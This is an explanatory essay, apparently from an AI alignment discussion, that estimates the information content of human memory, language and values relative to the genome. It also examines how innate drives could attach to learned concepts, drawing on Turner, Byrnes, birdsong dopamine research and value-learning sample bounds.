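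The press turned synaptic precision into a claim about memory. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* put the brain's storage capacity at around a quadrillion bytes. The article describes 100 billion neurons with "1,000 or more" connections each. At 5 bits per synapse, reaching a quadrillion bytes would take about 16,000 connections per neuron. That would make $1.6\times10^{15}$ synapses in all, which is more than even the highest of the published counts. These run from $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$, according to Merkle, in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*

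Merkle's more basic objection is that having many synapses doesn't mean they all add to memory, because the brain is highly redundant. *Capacity* is the most a store could hold, and *content* is what it has stored. A new hard drive has a large capacity and almost no content. The capacity figures may also be too high, because they assume that something can read every synapse directly. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* points out that an ideal observer could do this, but a brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons, and a network may not be able to safely retrieve everything its synapses could represent.

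### Measuring what people remember

One way to estimate how much information a learned world model holds is to test people's memory. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) used several methods, including measuring the rates at which information enters and leaves long-term memory. The estimates clustered around $10^9$ bits, or 125 megabytes. According to Merkle's summary, people retained about two bits per second whether the material was pictures, words or music. At sixteen waking hours a day, that rate would add up to about 3 billion bits over seventy years, before any forgetting.

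*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes one of Landauer's methods for converting memory performance into bits. People look at a series of pictures and later have to recognise them among new ones. Landauer modelled each remembered picture as a random string of bits. If the strings were very short, new pictures would often match a stored string by chance, so he could estimate the strings' length from people's accuracy. He estimated 10 to 14 bits per picture, and two much later studies, one of them with young children, found values in the same range.

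A person may store more than the fourteen bits needed to pass the recognition test. Someone who recognises a photograph of a street may also remember that a red car was parked there, which takes more bits. The test would not detect these extra bits without a question about the car. The method is therefore better at setting a minimum on how much people stored than a maximum.

Hunter criticised Landauer's estimates in 1988. In the title of his reply, Landauer called his result an estimate of "how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities". He had already speculated in the original paper that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain's capacity is so much larger than what it needs to store. By Zheng and Meister's count, synaptic capacity is about 500,000 times larger than Landauer's estimate of what people remember.

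### The size of a language

Mollica and Piantadosi's own estimate covers one large part of a world model, an adult's knowledge of English. They ask how uncertain a learner is before learning something and how uncertain she remains afterwards:

$$\Delta H = H[R] - H[R \mid D]$$

Here $R$ is what the learner has to find out, $D$ is the data she learns from, and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. She gains two bits when she learns which of four equally likely categories a sound belongs to.

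Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess for the whole language is 12.5 million bits, of which 12 million are for the meanings of words. They treat a meaning as a small region in a space with 300 dimensions. A child who has never heard "accordion" has no idea where in the space it belongs. After learning the word, she can place it near other instruments, though she may be unsure whether it includes concertinas. They use the distances between words in a database called WordNet to estimate that learning a meaning takes about one bit per dimension, or 300 bits per word. They assume an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms, which gives the 12 million bits.

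The other parts of language take much less information. The sounds of all those words take about 400,000 bits. Knowing roughly how common each word is takes 80,000 bits. This estimate comes from an experiment in which 251 people guessed which of two words was more frequent and were right 76.6% of the time, about the accuracy expected if people sorted words into only four levels of frequency. Grammar takes about 700 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated this by taking 111 textbook sentences meant to cover the main constructions of English, counting the ways to group the words in each, and adding up the bits needed to choose the right grouping every time.

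The estimate for meanings is the least certain because nobody has an accepted theory of what a meaning contains. The upper bound for the language is 41 million bits. The lower bound is 800,000, and it rests on a very different assumption, that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to work out which word goes with which. There are $40{,}000!$ possible pairings, and

$$\log_2(40{,}000!) \approx 554{,}000\ \text{bits}$$

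or about 14 bits per word. So matching a word to a concept that the learner already has may cost 14 bits, while placing its meaning in a space that she has to learn costs about 300. Even 300 bits don't include most of what people know about accordions, such as what they sound like or how the bellows move. Mollica and Piantadosi also leave out pragmatics, intonation, and knowledge of how particular people speak. Their total is about 1% of Landauer's, which is plausible if language is a modest part of what a person knows.

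### A ceiling from ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister try to set an upper limit on how much information the brain holds, based on how fast it could take information in. They estimate that people process about 10 bits per second when they act. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. A competitor who memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded takes in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second. The activities they survey range from about 5 to 50 bits per second.

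They then imagine someone who learns at 10 bits per second, never sleeps and lives for a hundred years:

$$10 \times 3.15\times10^{9}\ \text{seconds} \approx 3\times10^{10}\ \text{bits}$$

The total is just under 4 gigabytes. They describe the rate as that of a champion at memorising packs of cards, although the champion in their own table managed nearly 18 bits per second, which would give 7 gigabytes. Both totals are very generous, because they assume that someone memorises at this pace day and night for a century. They add the genome's information and estimate that all a brain ever needs to represent is about 5 gigabytes, four orders of magnitude below its synaptic capacity.

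The weak point is the step from behaviour to learning. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the rate measures how quickly a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a given task. For the typist, only the choice of key counts. The calculation treats small differences in how hard she presses and whatever she sees in the room as noise, so it misses anything her brain may be learning from the room.

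The estimated rate also depends on what we assume the listener already knows. An earlier study of 17 languages put speech at 39 bits per second. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how surprising each word of English conversation was given the words before it, and found only about 13 bits per second. A listener who has followed the conversation can predict much of what comes next, so she learns less from each word. The lower figure supports Zheng and Meister's order of magnitude for conversation.

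Sauerbrei and Pruszynski raised a stronger objection in a published comment. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of a human's information. Staying upright on a moving bus requires constant, rapid corrections that no typing test measures. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that he found the argument sound for conscious tasks and memories. The objection affects the size of the world model only to the extent that the brain retains something from controlling movement. It can discard each correction after using it, but the skill of balancing is learned and has to be stored.

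The brain might also learn from the roughly one billion bits per second that the eyes take in, without the person being able to report what it has learned. To estimate how much, Zheng and Meister consider experiments on kittens raised among vertical stripes. If a kitten's visual system adapted perfectly to a world in which edges covered only 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180, it would have learned $\log_2(180/40)$, or about 2 bits. Other general statistics of natural images are just as compact, because they are much the same across the visual field.

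This answer works for edge angles but doesn't extend easily to the rest of vision. Knowing how cloth folds, or what a particular friend looks like from behind, takes more than a few statistics that hold everywhere in an image. Zheng and Meister concede that unconscious learning could exceed their limit, but say nobody has convincingly proposed how. Zador is more open to the possibility. He notes that children get far too few labelled examples to learn to recognise objects from them, and suggests that evolution may have found a powerful way to learn from raw sensory input, although he thinks inborn circuitry explains more. Nobody has measured what fraction of that input the brain keeps, but if it kept one bit in a million, it would accumulate about $3\times10^{12}$ bits in a century, a hundred times Zheng and Meister's ceiling.

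### What the choice of numbers does to the ratio

The table divides each estimate for the brain by three sizes from the previous section: 6.2 billion bits for the whole genome, about 500 million for the 8.2% of it that appears to be functional, and 400,000 based on Byrnes's guess about the reward circuitry.

| Estimate for the brain | Bits | Divided by whole genome | Divided by functional genome | Divided by guess for drives |
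|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity: list of all connections | 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 600,000 | 7 million | 9 billion |
| Capacity: strengths of all synapses | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 80,000 | 1 million | 1.25 billion |
| Content: ceiling for a century of learning | 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 5 | 60 | 75,000 |
| Content: adult memory | 10<sup>9</sup> | 0.16 | 2 | 2,500 |
| Content: knowledge of English | 1.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 0.002 | 0.025 | 31 |

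Dividing the size of the list of connections by the size of the whole genome compares two capacities. The resulting ratio of 600,000 is good evidence that DNA could not specify the brain synapse by synapse. But we can't conclude from it that a person's knowledge is 600,000 times larger than her genome, because growth rules and chance could account for most of the list.

For knowledge, the fairer comparison is between adult memory and functional DNA, and by that measure memory holds only about twice as much information. Both estimates are rough. Functional DNA probably holds less than two bits per base, and memory tests miss much of what people know, so correcting either estimate would raise the ratio. Weak selection may also have stored information elsewhere in the genome, which would lower it. A learned world model could still hold far more information than the genome, but the measured part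 of human memory doesn't establish that.

The argument about motivation should instead compare the content of the world model with the content of the innate drives. Landauer's estimate and Byrnes's guess are a reasonable match here, since both leave out the machinery needed to read the information. Landauer counted what experience adds to a brain that can already learn, and Byrnes imagined a description for a reader who already understands hunger and pain. Their ratio of 2,500 would make the drives very small compared with the world model. But Byrnes's number, unlike Landauer's, doesn't come from experiments. If the drives took 5 megabytes, which the evidence from DNA easily allows, the world model would be only 25 times larger. Dividing the size of the list of connections by the same 5 megabytes would still give a ratio of about 90 million, but that ratio compares everything the brain's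 wiring could be with what the genome actually specifies.

Unconscious learning could make the contrast between the world model and the drives much more robust. If the brain kept one in every million bits it receives from the senses, its world model would be 75,000 times larger than even 5 megabytes of drives, and a hundredfold error in Byrnes's guess would hardly matter.

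## How can innate drives attach to concepts learned after birth?

An adult may fear death, worry about her family and resent a colleague who cheats. She was born without the concepts of death, family or cheating. If innate drives helped to form these values, something must have linked the drives to the neurons that came to represent those concepts. In his 2022 essay, Turner argued that the genome can't make such links directly.

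Turner's main example is the fear of death. To hardwire it, the genome would have to build a circuit that becomes active only when a person thinks about death. That circuit would need input from the neurons that represent death. But people learn the concept, and the cortical neurons that represent it probably differ from person to person. Even the broad area that handles language varies in position. Turner applied the same argument to thoughts of cheating on a partner, falling for a scam or meeting someone of higher status.

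Signals near the senses are easier for the genome to use. The cells that carry information out of the eye are in predictable places, so the genome could connect them to a simple detector for cute faces, and connect that detector to reward. Turner does not object to circuits like this.

Learned concepts might still end up in a predictable arrangement. If every brain stored edges in one area, shapes in the next and people in a third, a circuit could find "person" by its position relative to the others. Turner answered that people born blind develop a very different brain layout yet still care about others. A critic replied that nobody knows how the brain's physical layout corresponds to its computations, so the differences might not affect the concept of a person.

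### What does "inaccessible" rule out?

Turner's title described human values as "inaccessible" to the genome, a word several readers objected to. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought it was too strong because people might disagree about whether a method is roundabout or counts as direct specification. Turner pointed to his narrow definition, a hardcoded circuit that is active when someone thinks about death and inactive otherwise. He agrees that genes influence what people value, and compares this influence to the way most people develop neurons that detect edges. In his view, the genome specifies a learning process that reliably produces these neurons, rather than the neurons themselves.

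Another commenter argued that "directly specified" has no clear meaning, because any genome can specify any brain under a suitable choice of code. The commenter suggested measuring how much information a person's genome and her environment each give about her values. This question is more precise, but nobody has the data to answer it.

A more concrete objection held that the genome could identify a concept by examples. It might hold a compressed equivalent of ten pictures of trees and, once the brain has matured, connect a drive to whichever neuron responds to them most strongly. For death, the examples could include whatever follows serious illness or resembles dreamless sleep. Turner granted that this is possible in principle, but he put the chance that such methods explain a significant part of human mental life at about 4% to 8%, because many such schemes sound plausible and then fail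 when someone tries them.

He later lowered a similar estimate from 8% to 3%, partly because of an old dispute over whether chicks' pecking is innate. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had said it was, but other research traced it to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. If even pecking develops this way, an inborn detector for an abstract concept seems less likely.

One commenter thought Turner had overlooked the body. Animals had circuits for handling hunger, danger and mating long before they had a cortex. If the cortex learns to predict the signals from these circuits, its concepts become tied to those signals. For example, imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off a bodily fear response. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives the genome reliable access to abstract concepts. They disagreed less than the word "inaccessible"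 suggests, since both thought that learning has to make the connection.

### Training a predictor on an inborn signal

Byrnes proposes a mechanism for this learning. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025), a later chapter of his series, he describes the difficulty as a *symbol grounding problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the problem of connecting abstract symbols to the things they stand for. Byrnes adds that a learning algorithm needs a signal that marks its guesses as right or wrong, and something has to compute that signal, so it isn't enough to say that the algorithm finds the right neurons.

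In his theory, inborn circuits compute it, and the Thought Assessors find the relevant concepts by learning to predict it. Marblestone explains the idea in Asterisk with the example of laughter, which many biologists think evolved to signal play. Byrnes believes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger but has no other reason to think the danger is serious. Marblestone says researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. The link to learned concepts would then form in four steps:

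1. A father tickles his baby. Her inborn detector responds to the touch and the lack of any real threat. She laughs, and the detector's signal also reaches her laughter assessor.
2. Many neurons in her world model are active at the same time. Some represent her father's playful behaviour and others represent the kitchen. The assessor receives input from all of them and produces a prediction of the signal.
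3. Learning strengthens the inputs that improve the prediction and weakens the rest.
4. The remaining inputs can now activate the assessor without any tickling. At first her father only has to creep towards her with his hands raised. Years later, a friend's mock insult has the same effect.

The hypothalamus receives only the assessor's prediction that laughter is appropriate, not the concept of a mock insult, which it couldn't process.

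A standard learning rule fits this description, although Byrnes doesn't commit himself to a particular formula. Let $x_i$ be 1 when concept $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, let $w_i$ be the strength of its connection to the assessor, and let $s$ be the inborn signal. The assessor's prediction $p$ and the change in each connection are

$$p = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = \eta\,(s-p)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. With $\eta = 0.5$ and all connections starting at zero, a few events are enough to separate play from the kitchen:

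| Event | Signal $s$ | Prediction $p$ | Strength of "play" afterwards | Strength of "kitchen" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickling in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Breakfast in the kitchen | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tickling in the garden | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Breakfast in the kitchen | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Tickling in the garden | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

If these events continue, "play" approaches 1 and "kitchen" approaches 0.

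However, after enough jokes, step 4 would make the assessor stop responding to them. When a friend makes a joke, the assessor predicts laughter, but nobody is tickling anyone, so $s$ should be 0 and the rule would treat the prediction as a mistake.

Byrnes's examples contain two ways to prevent this. The inborn circuit can stop training the assessor after a certain age, which fixes the connections permanently. Or it can output the assessor's prediction, so that $s$ equals $p$ and there is no error to correct. He uses the second method to explain why small children fear strangers. In his sketch, inborn detectors in the brainstem register that an adult is probably present, but not whether the child knows the person, and a brainstem circuit produces fear by default. If the child's assessors have learned to predict comfort and safety around that adult, the circuit outputs their prediction instead,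 so only strangers remain frightening. A laughter circuit could similarly output the assessor's prediction unless it detected a real threat.

Some social drives depend on another person's feelings, which no simple sensor can detect. Byrnes suggests that assessors could also supply this information. Suppose an assessor has learned to predict a cringe when something hits a person's own stomach. Thinking of someone else's stomach being hit activates some of the same neurons, so it should produce a weaker version of that prediction. An inborn circuit could treat the weak signal as a sign of what the other person feels. A very simplified form of envy would be a rule that produces negative reward when a person is unhappy and someone else is happy.

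Byrnes presents these as sketches of the kind of algorithm that researchers should look for. He believes in the last mechanism partly because he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. That argument will persuade only people who already accept his premises, and he acknowledges that someone could treat the difficulty as a reason to reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

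### Where do the missing bits come from?

Suppose a child's world model contains a million concepts that could feed into her laughter assessor, and that only "playful attack" is the right one. Picking it out takes

$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9 \text{ bits}$$

or at least 20 yes-or-no answers.

The right address for a learned concept differs from child to child, so no inherited address could be right for all of them. Even a genome a thousand times larger would have this problem. The genome already has plenty of room, since a 20-bit address fits in ten bases and a thousand drives with separate addresses would take only 2.5 kilobytes.

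Experience can supply the bits instead. At each moment the inborn detector is either active or inactive, which gives the child's brain a yes-or-no label for whatever her world model is representing. Suppose each wrong concept is active at a random half of all moments. Each label then rules out about half the remaining wrong concepts, because their activity doesn't match it. After twenty moments, about one wrong concept out of the million is left. After thirty, the chance that any are left is about one in a thousand.

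Most real concepts are active far less often. Suppose that "playful attack" and the wrong concepts are each active 1% of the time, independently of one another. A moment without the laughter signal rules out only the few concepts that happen to be active. A moment with the signal rules out 99% of the wrong ones, so three such moments reduce a million to about one. The average label carries

$$-0.01\log_2 0.01 - 0.99\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

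which means that the child needs about 250 labelled moments to collect 20 bits. A real assessor would probably need more, because labels are sometimes wrong and it may have to combine several concepts.

If $A$ is the address of the right concept, $D$ the inborn detector and $E$ the child's experience, including what her world model was representing at each moment, then

$$H(A \mid D) \approx 20 \text{ bits}, \qquad H(A \mid D, E) \approx 0$$

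where $H$ is uncertainty. The genome may spend thousands of bits on the detector, but those bits are the same in every child and don't identify the neurons for any learned concept. The detector sorts experience into moments that call for laughter and moments that don't, and this sorted experience provides the address.

### When two concepts occur together

Labels can't separate two concepts that are always active at the same time. Suppose a girl's grandfather is the only person who tickles her, and he does it every time she sees him. "Grandfather" and "playful attack" are then always active together, so seeing him more often doesn't give her the one bit needed to separate them. Under the learning rule above, each connection settles at 0.5. She then responds only half as strongly as usual to a playful cousin, and she half expects to laugh when she sees her grandfather, even if he isn't playing.

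The funeral could correct the mistake because it presents the two concepts separately. But the mechanisms that let laughter persist without tickling can also preserve a mistake. If the assessor has stopped learning, the funeral won't correct it. If the innate circuit adopts the assessor's prediction, each inappropriate laugh counts as confirmation of that prediction.

A gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object that it sees between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then follows it around. The object is nearly always its mother, but goslings separated from their mothers have formed lasting attachments to boots and boxes. Byrnes suggests that a simple image processor in the brainstem marks anything roughly mother-like during those hours, and that an assessor learns what the marked object looks like and then stops learning. He says he hasn't read enough imprinting research to know whether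 this is correct.

Jacob Cannell, who proposed a similar mechanism called "proxy matching", considers imprinting evidence that evolution has solved Turner's problem. The inborn cue only has to distinguish the right concept from its competitors early in learning, in a normal environment. Turner replied that the cues in imprinting are directly visible, so these concepts were never inaccessible in his sense. This reply is fair for geese, but it has less force against a longer chain in which each learned concept helps provide labels for the next.

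### A program that learned to find hands

Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) built a short chain of this kind in software, described in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*. They asked how infants learn to recognise hands and to tell where someone is looking, tasks that were very difficult for computer vision at the time. Their program learned from ordinary videos with no hands labelled. It started with a detector for *mover events*, in which a moving part of the image touches a stationary part and makes it move or change. Hands cause many such events, so the detector gave the program a rough label for "hand".

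From these labels, the program learned to recognise hands by their appearance and by their surroundings. It could then find them in still images, which lack the original motion cue. The Weizmann Institute's *Seeing Like a Baby* reports that the team also tried videos filmed as if a baby were watching its own hand. According to the abstract of a talk Ullman gave at the Technion, the program learned more effectively from mover events than from the alternative cues.

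The program then used the same events to learn about gaze, since people tend to look at an object as they reach for it. Weizmann Institute's *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts* explains that the program took an image of the person's face at the start of each mover event and learned to associate it with the direction from the face to the point of contact. Ullman's slides for CBMM, a research centre at MIT, describe a test on 700 images of eight people, in which the program only judged people it had not seen in training. Its accuracy approached that of adults under similar conditions, although it relied mainly on the direction of the head.

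The experiment shows that a crude cue can be enough to teach a concept that the cue doesn't define, but not that infants learn this way. The program also needed a face detector from the start, which Ullman and colleagues justified with evidence from child development. *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* reports that infants prefer face-like patterns of dots to inverted ones very early in life, but that researchers still debate whether innate mechanisms cause the attraction to faces. Some experimenters claim to have found the preference in foetuses, but others have questioned their methods.

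The program had no drives, so it demonstrates only the part of Byrnes's mechanism that finds a concept. Hands and gaze are also close to what a camera records. A participant who defended Turner's argument accepted that the genome could use tricks like these for concepts close to the senses, but expected them to fail for more abstract ones.

### Teaching signals in songbirds

Young male zebra finches learn to sing by memorising an adult tutor's song and then practising it thousands of times without any outside reward. As *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) points out, the bird must somehow construct its own reward signal from the memory. The genome can't contain this signal in full, because the correct song depends on which tutor the bird hears.

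In *Dopamine Neurons Encode Performance Error in Singing Birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) recorded from dopamine neurons in singing finches and sometimes played a distorted sound over a syllable, so that the bird heard itself make a mistake. The neurons became less active after a distorted syllable and more active when the bird expected a distortion that didn't come.

Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) describes a further test in which experimenters distorted one syllable half of the time and another 20% of the time. The neurons responded more strongly to clean versions of the first syllable than to clean versions of the second. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird should expect an average of 0.5 for the first syllable and 0.8 for the second. A clean result then exceeds expectations by 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second.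 The bird's brain must therefore keep a learned estimate of how well each part of the song usually goes.

*Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* (2018) found that bursts of noise could attract birds to a place, even though similar noise works as an error signal for song, so the birds probably don't simply dislike the noise. It also reports that fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in the relevant region connect to the vocal system, and that these were the ones carrying the song signal.

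Other experiments show that the dopamine affects learning. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) cite work in which researchers activated these dopamine connections whenever a bird sang a syllable at a higher pitch, and the bird raised the syllable's pitch. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* (2025) reports that young finches copy their tutor poorly if they lose dopamine in Area X, the brain region that receives the signal. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) blocked the dopamine signal in adult birds at the start of each song sequence, and the birds' songs gradually deteriorated.

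Marblestone suggests that a songbird's brain first builds something like a Thought Assessor for matching the tutor's song, then uses it to train the bird's singing. The recordings fit this account but don't identify the assessor. Songbirds are also an unusually favourable case because they have separate, specialised circuits for song, so evolution could have wired the teaching signal to a predictable part of the brain. Turner's argument concerns concepts that have no such reserved place in the brain.

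| Claim | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn circuits produce social drives | Neurons in the mouse hypothalamus | Found in animals |
| A teaching signal can depend on learned expectations | Recordings from finches (Gadagkar and colleagues) | Found in animals |
| Changing this signal changes what the animal learns | Experiments on dopamine in finches | Found in animals |
| A crude cue can train a recogniser that works without the cue | Program by Ullman and colleagues | Shown in software |
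| The mammalian brain has a learned predictor for each of many inborn signals | Indirect, such as the separate dopamine channels in fruit flies | Hypothesis |
| Such predictors link human drives to concepts like status | Introspection and a lack of known alternatives | Hypothesis |

### Do heritable values refute the argument?

Geoffrey Miller, the evolutionary psychologist who wrote the behaviour-genetics critique of shard theory, thinks Turner's problem is imaginary. In his view, genes that happen to build a slightly better brain spread through the population, whatever the details of the wiring, so a genome doesn't have to inspect an adult brain to find the concept of death. Miller argues that Turner's reasoning would also imply that genomes can't specify hearts or retinas.

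A commenter replied that Miller had answered a question about evolution when the dispute was about development. Selection can favour people who avoid dying, but the open question is what the selected genes do as a brain grows. For a blink reflex, they can build a circuit in the brainstem before birth. An aversion to death in the abstract needs a longer process, because the child first has to learn what death is. Miller's examples of hearts and retinas don't settle the question, because those organs grow in the same place in everyone, while a learned concept may form in different places in different brains.

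Miller's other evidence is that values are heritable. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 0.49. He also notes that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He argues that if genes only set up a few crude rewards before birth, their influence should shrink as experience accumulates.

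Heritability is a ratio of variances:

$$h^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(P)}$$

Heritability is the share of a trait's total variation that genetic differences cause. Having two feet has a heritability near zero, because accidents cause most of the exceptions, yet the genome guides the growth of feet. Suppose a single gene variant, carried by half the population, adds one point to people's enjoyment of risk, producing a variance of 0.25. If experience independently adds another 0.25, the heritability is 0.5, although the genetic difference between any two people is at most one bit. The circuit that allows people to enjoy risk might take thousands of bits to specify, but if everyone has the same circuit, it adds nothing to the heritability.

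Miller accepts that behaviour genetics explains variation in traits, not the mechanisms of development. His figures also conflict less with shard theory than he suggests, since one of its developers said he already expected genes to explain about half the variation in a typical trait. Byrnes is also unsurprised that heritability rises with age. A person whose inborn rewards make authoritarian ideas appealing may not encounter them during a sheltered childhood. As an adult she has more chances to find them, so her opinions reflect her genes more closely.

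Miller has a stronger point about the richness of inborn preferences. He notes that animals learn to avoid a food more readily when nausea begins minutes or hours after eating, the delay expected from poison, than when it begins at once. Evolution has evidently shaped which associations animals learn easily. It could also shape the inputs to a Thought Assessor, and Byrnes's sketch of imprinting already assumes that the assessor starts connected mainly to vision.

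Suppose the million concepts in the example form in a thousand regions of a thousand concepts each, and every child's concept of playful attack forms in the same region. A genome that connects the laughter assessor only to that region supplies about 10 of the 20 bits needed to identify the concept, and experience has to supply the other 10. Some division like this is likely, because the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly inborn, even in Byrnes's account. Nobody has measured how much of the information comes from each source for any human drive.

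## Are human values short pointers into learned concepts?

If a person's values do little more than pick out things she already has concepts for, then $K(V|W)$, the number of extra bits needed to specify her values given her world model, could be very small.

### The cost of naming what someone wants

A world model with a million concepts, like the child's in the laughter example, needs about 20 bits to name any one of them. Another 8 bits can record how much the person likes or dislikes it, on a scale with 256 levels. Someone with 100 values would need

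$$100 \times (20 + 8) = 2{,}800 \text{ bits}$$

or 350 bytes, about five lines of plain text. (A code that ignores the order of the list saves another 500 bits or so.) Landauer's estimate of everything an adult remembers is over 350,000 times larger.

The total depends much more on the number of values than on the size of the world model. Doubling the number of values doubles the total, while doubling the number of concepts adds only one bit to each address, or 100 bits in all. For a person with feelings about hundreds of thousands of things, it would take fewer bits to leave out the addresses and list a weight for every concept in order. That takes 8 million bits, or 1 megabyte, still under 1% of Landauer's estimate.

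Similar concepts also tend to get similar weights. For example, a person who loves roses probably likes tulips. Mollica and Piantadosi placed word meanings in a space with 300 dimensions. A rule that scores every concept by its position in such a space could need only one number per dimension. At 8 bits per number, 2,400 bits would cover all one million concepts. Each concept that the rule got badly wrong would need its own 28-bit correction.

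All of this assumes that values are weights on concepts a person already has, which is a claim about psychology that arithmetic can't settle.

### Values as words

Beren Millidge gives a reason to believe that human values are short pointers into learned concepts. He points out that inborn rewards settle few choices for someone who has food and shelter. Hunger, for example, doesn't help a well-fed person choose a career. In his account, she relies instead on a learned idea of what she *should* do, which comes mostly from her culture. People talk constantly about right and wrong, so a brain that learns to predict what it hears forms clear concepts of honesty, loyalty and so on. Praise and blame attach reward to these concepts, and she can then plan by imagining what an honest person would do.

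The reward also spreads to neighbouring concepts. If a woman approves of one policy and keeps hearing people mention it with another, the two move closer in her world model, and she starts to approve of the second. Millidge uses this to explain why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions correlate, and why propaganda works by mere repetition. This would also shorten the description of her values, because her world model already groups the policies and one pointer can cover them all.

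Millidge concludes that values are "highly compressible", although he doubts that any description could capture them perfectly. He calls the account speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong. He thinks values exist as trained habits of thought, as well as concepts and the rewards attached to them, and these habits often persist after a person has given up the values behind them. The habits may not compress well, because a pointer to something the person cares about won't describe a habit left over from a value they no longer hold.

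Readers of Millidge's essay raised several objections. One was that the older drives stay active, because evolution selected for people who seek mates and status as well as food. Millidge replied that a drive for status works through whatever a person's society honours, so the same drive can support very different values. Another reader saw no reason to favour words over other learned concepts. That objection matters for Millidge's theory but not for the arithmetic, since a pointer can still pick out a concept that has no name.

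The most important objection was that drives shape the world model, because they steer what people do and pay attention to, and therefore what they learn. Babies stare at faces long before they have a practical use for recognising them. Millidge agreed that attention affects what the brain learns from, but he thought a brain that only tried to predict its surroundings would discover faces anyway.

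If the objection is right, values are less independent of drives than Millidge claims, but the pointers get shorter. A birdwatcher may have separate concepts for 400 species of bird and only one for all mosses, so anyone who could inspect her world model would guess what she cares about. If her thousand most detailed concepts included everything she valued, each pointer would take 10 bits instead of 20. Drives that shape both $W$ and $V$ increase the information that $W$ and $V$ share, and the chain rule subtracts this shared information from the number of bits needed to specify $V$.

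### A few dimensions of motivation

The few narrow channels of motivation proposed in *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* would be a related kind of simplicity. The essay argues for them by estimating how hard it would be to infer someone's values from her behaviour. It uses a formula by the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, who treat reward as a weighted sum of $k$ known features of a situation. The number of demonstrations $m$ that is enough to learn to behave about as well as the demonstrator is

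$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error one will tolerate, $\delta$ is the chance of failure, and $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. The essay takes $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which gives these results:

| How far ahead the person plans | Demonstrations for 10 features | Demonstrations for 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps ($\gamma = 0.9$) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
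| About 100 steps ($\gamma = 0.99$) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The essay concludes that learning complex values would take at least 20 billion demonstrations, which would be hopeless. But the formula only gives a number that would be sufficient, so a better method might need far fewer. Even the favourable case of 120 million demonstrations is impractical, since one person would have to give one every 21 seconds for eighty years. The author accepts that the task would not be easy even with few dimensions.

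The essay also proposes a test in which researchers ask people to choose between pairs of options that bear on their values, then use the first $N$ answers to predict the rest. If the values have $k$ dimensions, the predictions should stop improving much once $N$ is somewhere between the order of $k \log k$ and $k^2$. For ten dimensions, the author expects this levelling off at about 150 comparisons. The prediction is loose because the two expressions leave out constant factors. The essay gives no results from the test.

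A bend at 150 would be evidence of few dimensions, but not of a short description. The number of dimensions depends on the features that the observer starts with. To a rabbi, a woman who eats only kosher food has a preference with one dimension. An observer who records only ingredients and cooking methods needs many dimensions to predict what she will eat, and has to learn the dietary laws to reduce them to one. When a commenter raised the general point, a reply conceded that the description length of each dimension could be high, "but not arbitrarily high". For artificial agents, *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (Todorov and Sabatelli, 2026) shows that a narrow bottleneck can be enough when the values the agent has to learn are low-dimensional. The proposed test would have to determine whether human values are low-dimensional.

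Another commenter doubted that the genome had anything to do with how simple human values are. He argued that any effective learning algorithm has to favour simple solutions, so values would tend somewhat towards simplicity even if the genome were huge. He thought human values were not particularly simple, but still too small to fill all the brain's spare capacity.

### What the genome limits

The five-step argument relies on the genome more directly. Let $G$ be the genome, $E$ a complete record of everything else that reaches the person, from the egg cell onwards, and $R$ the chance events in her development. (In the first section, $R$ stood for inborn machinery.) With the whole genome and chance included, the first section's limit becomes

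$$K(V \mid E, R) \le K(G) + c$$

for some constant $c$. The genome's capacity of 775 megabytes is six times Landauer's estimate of everything she remembers, so the limit allows extremely complicated values.

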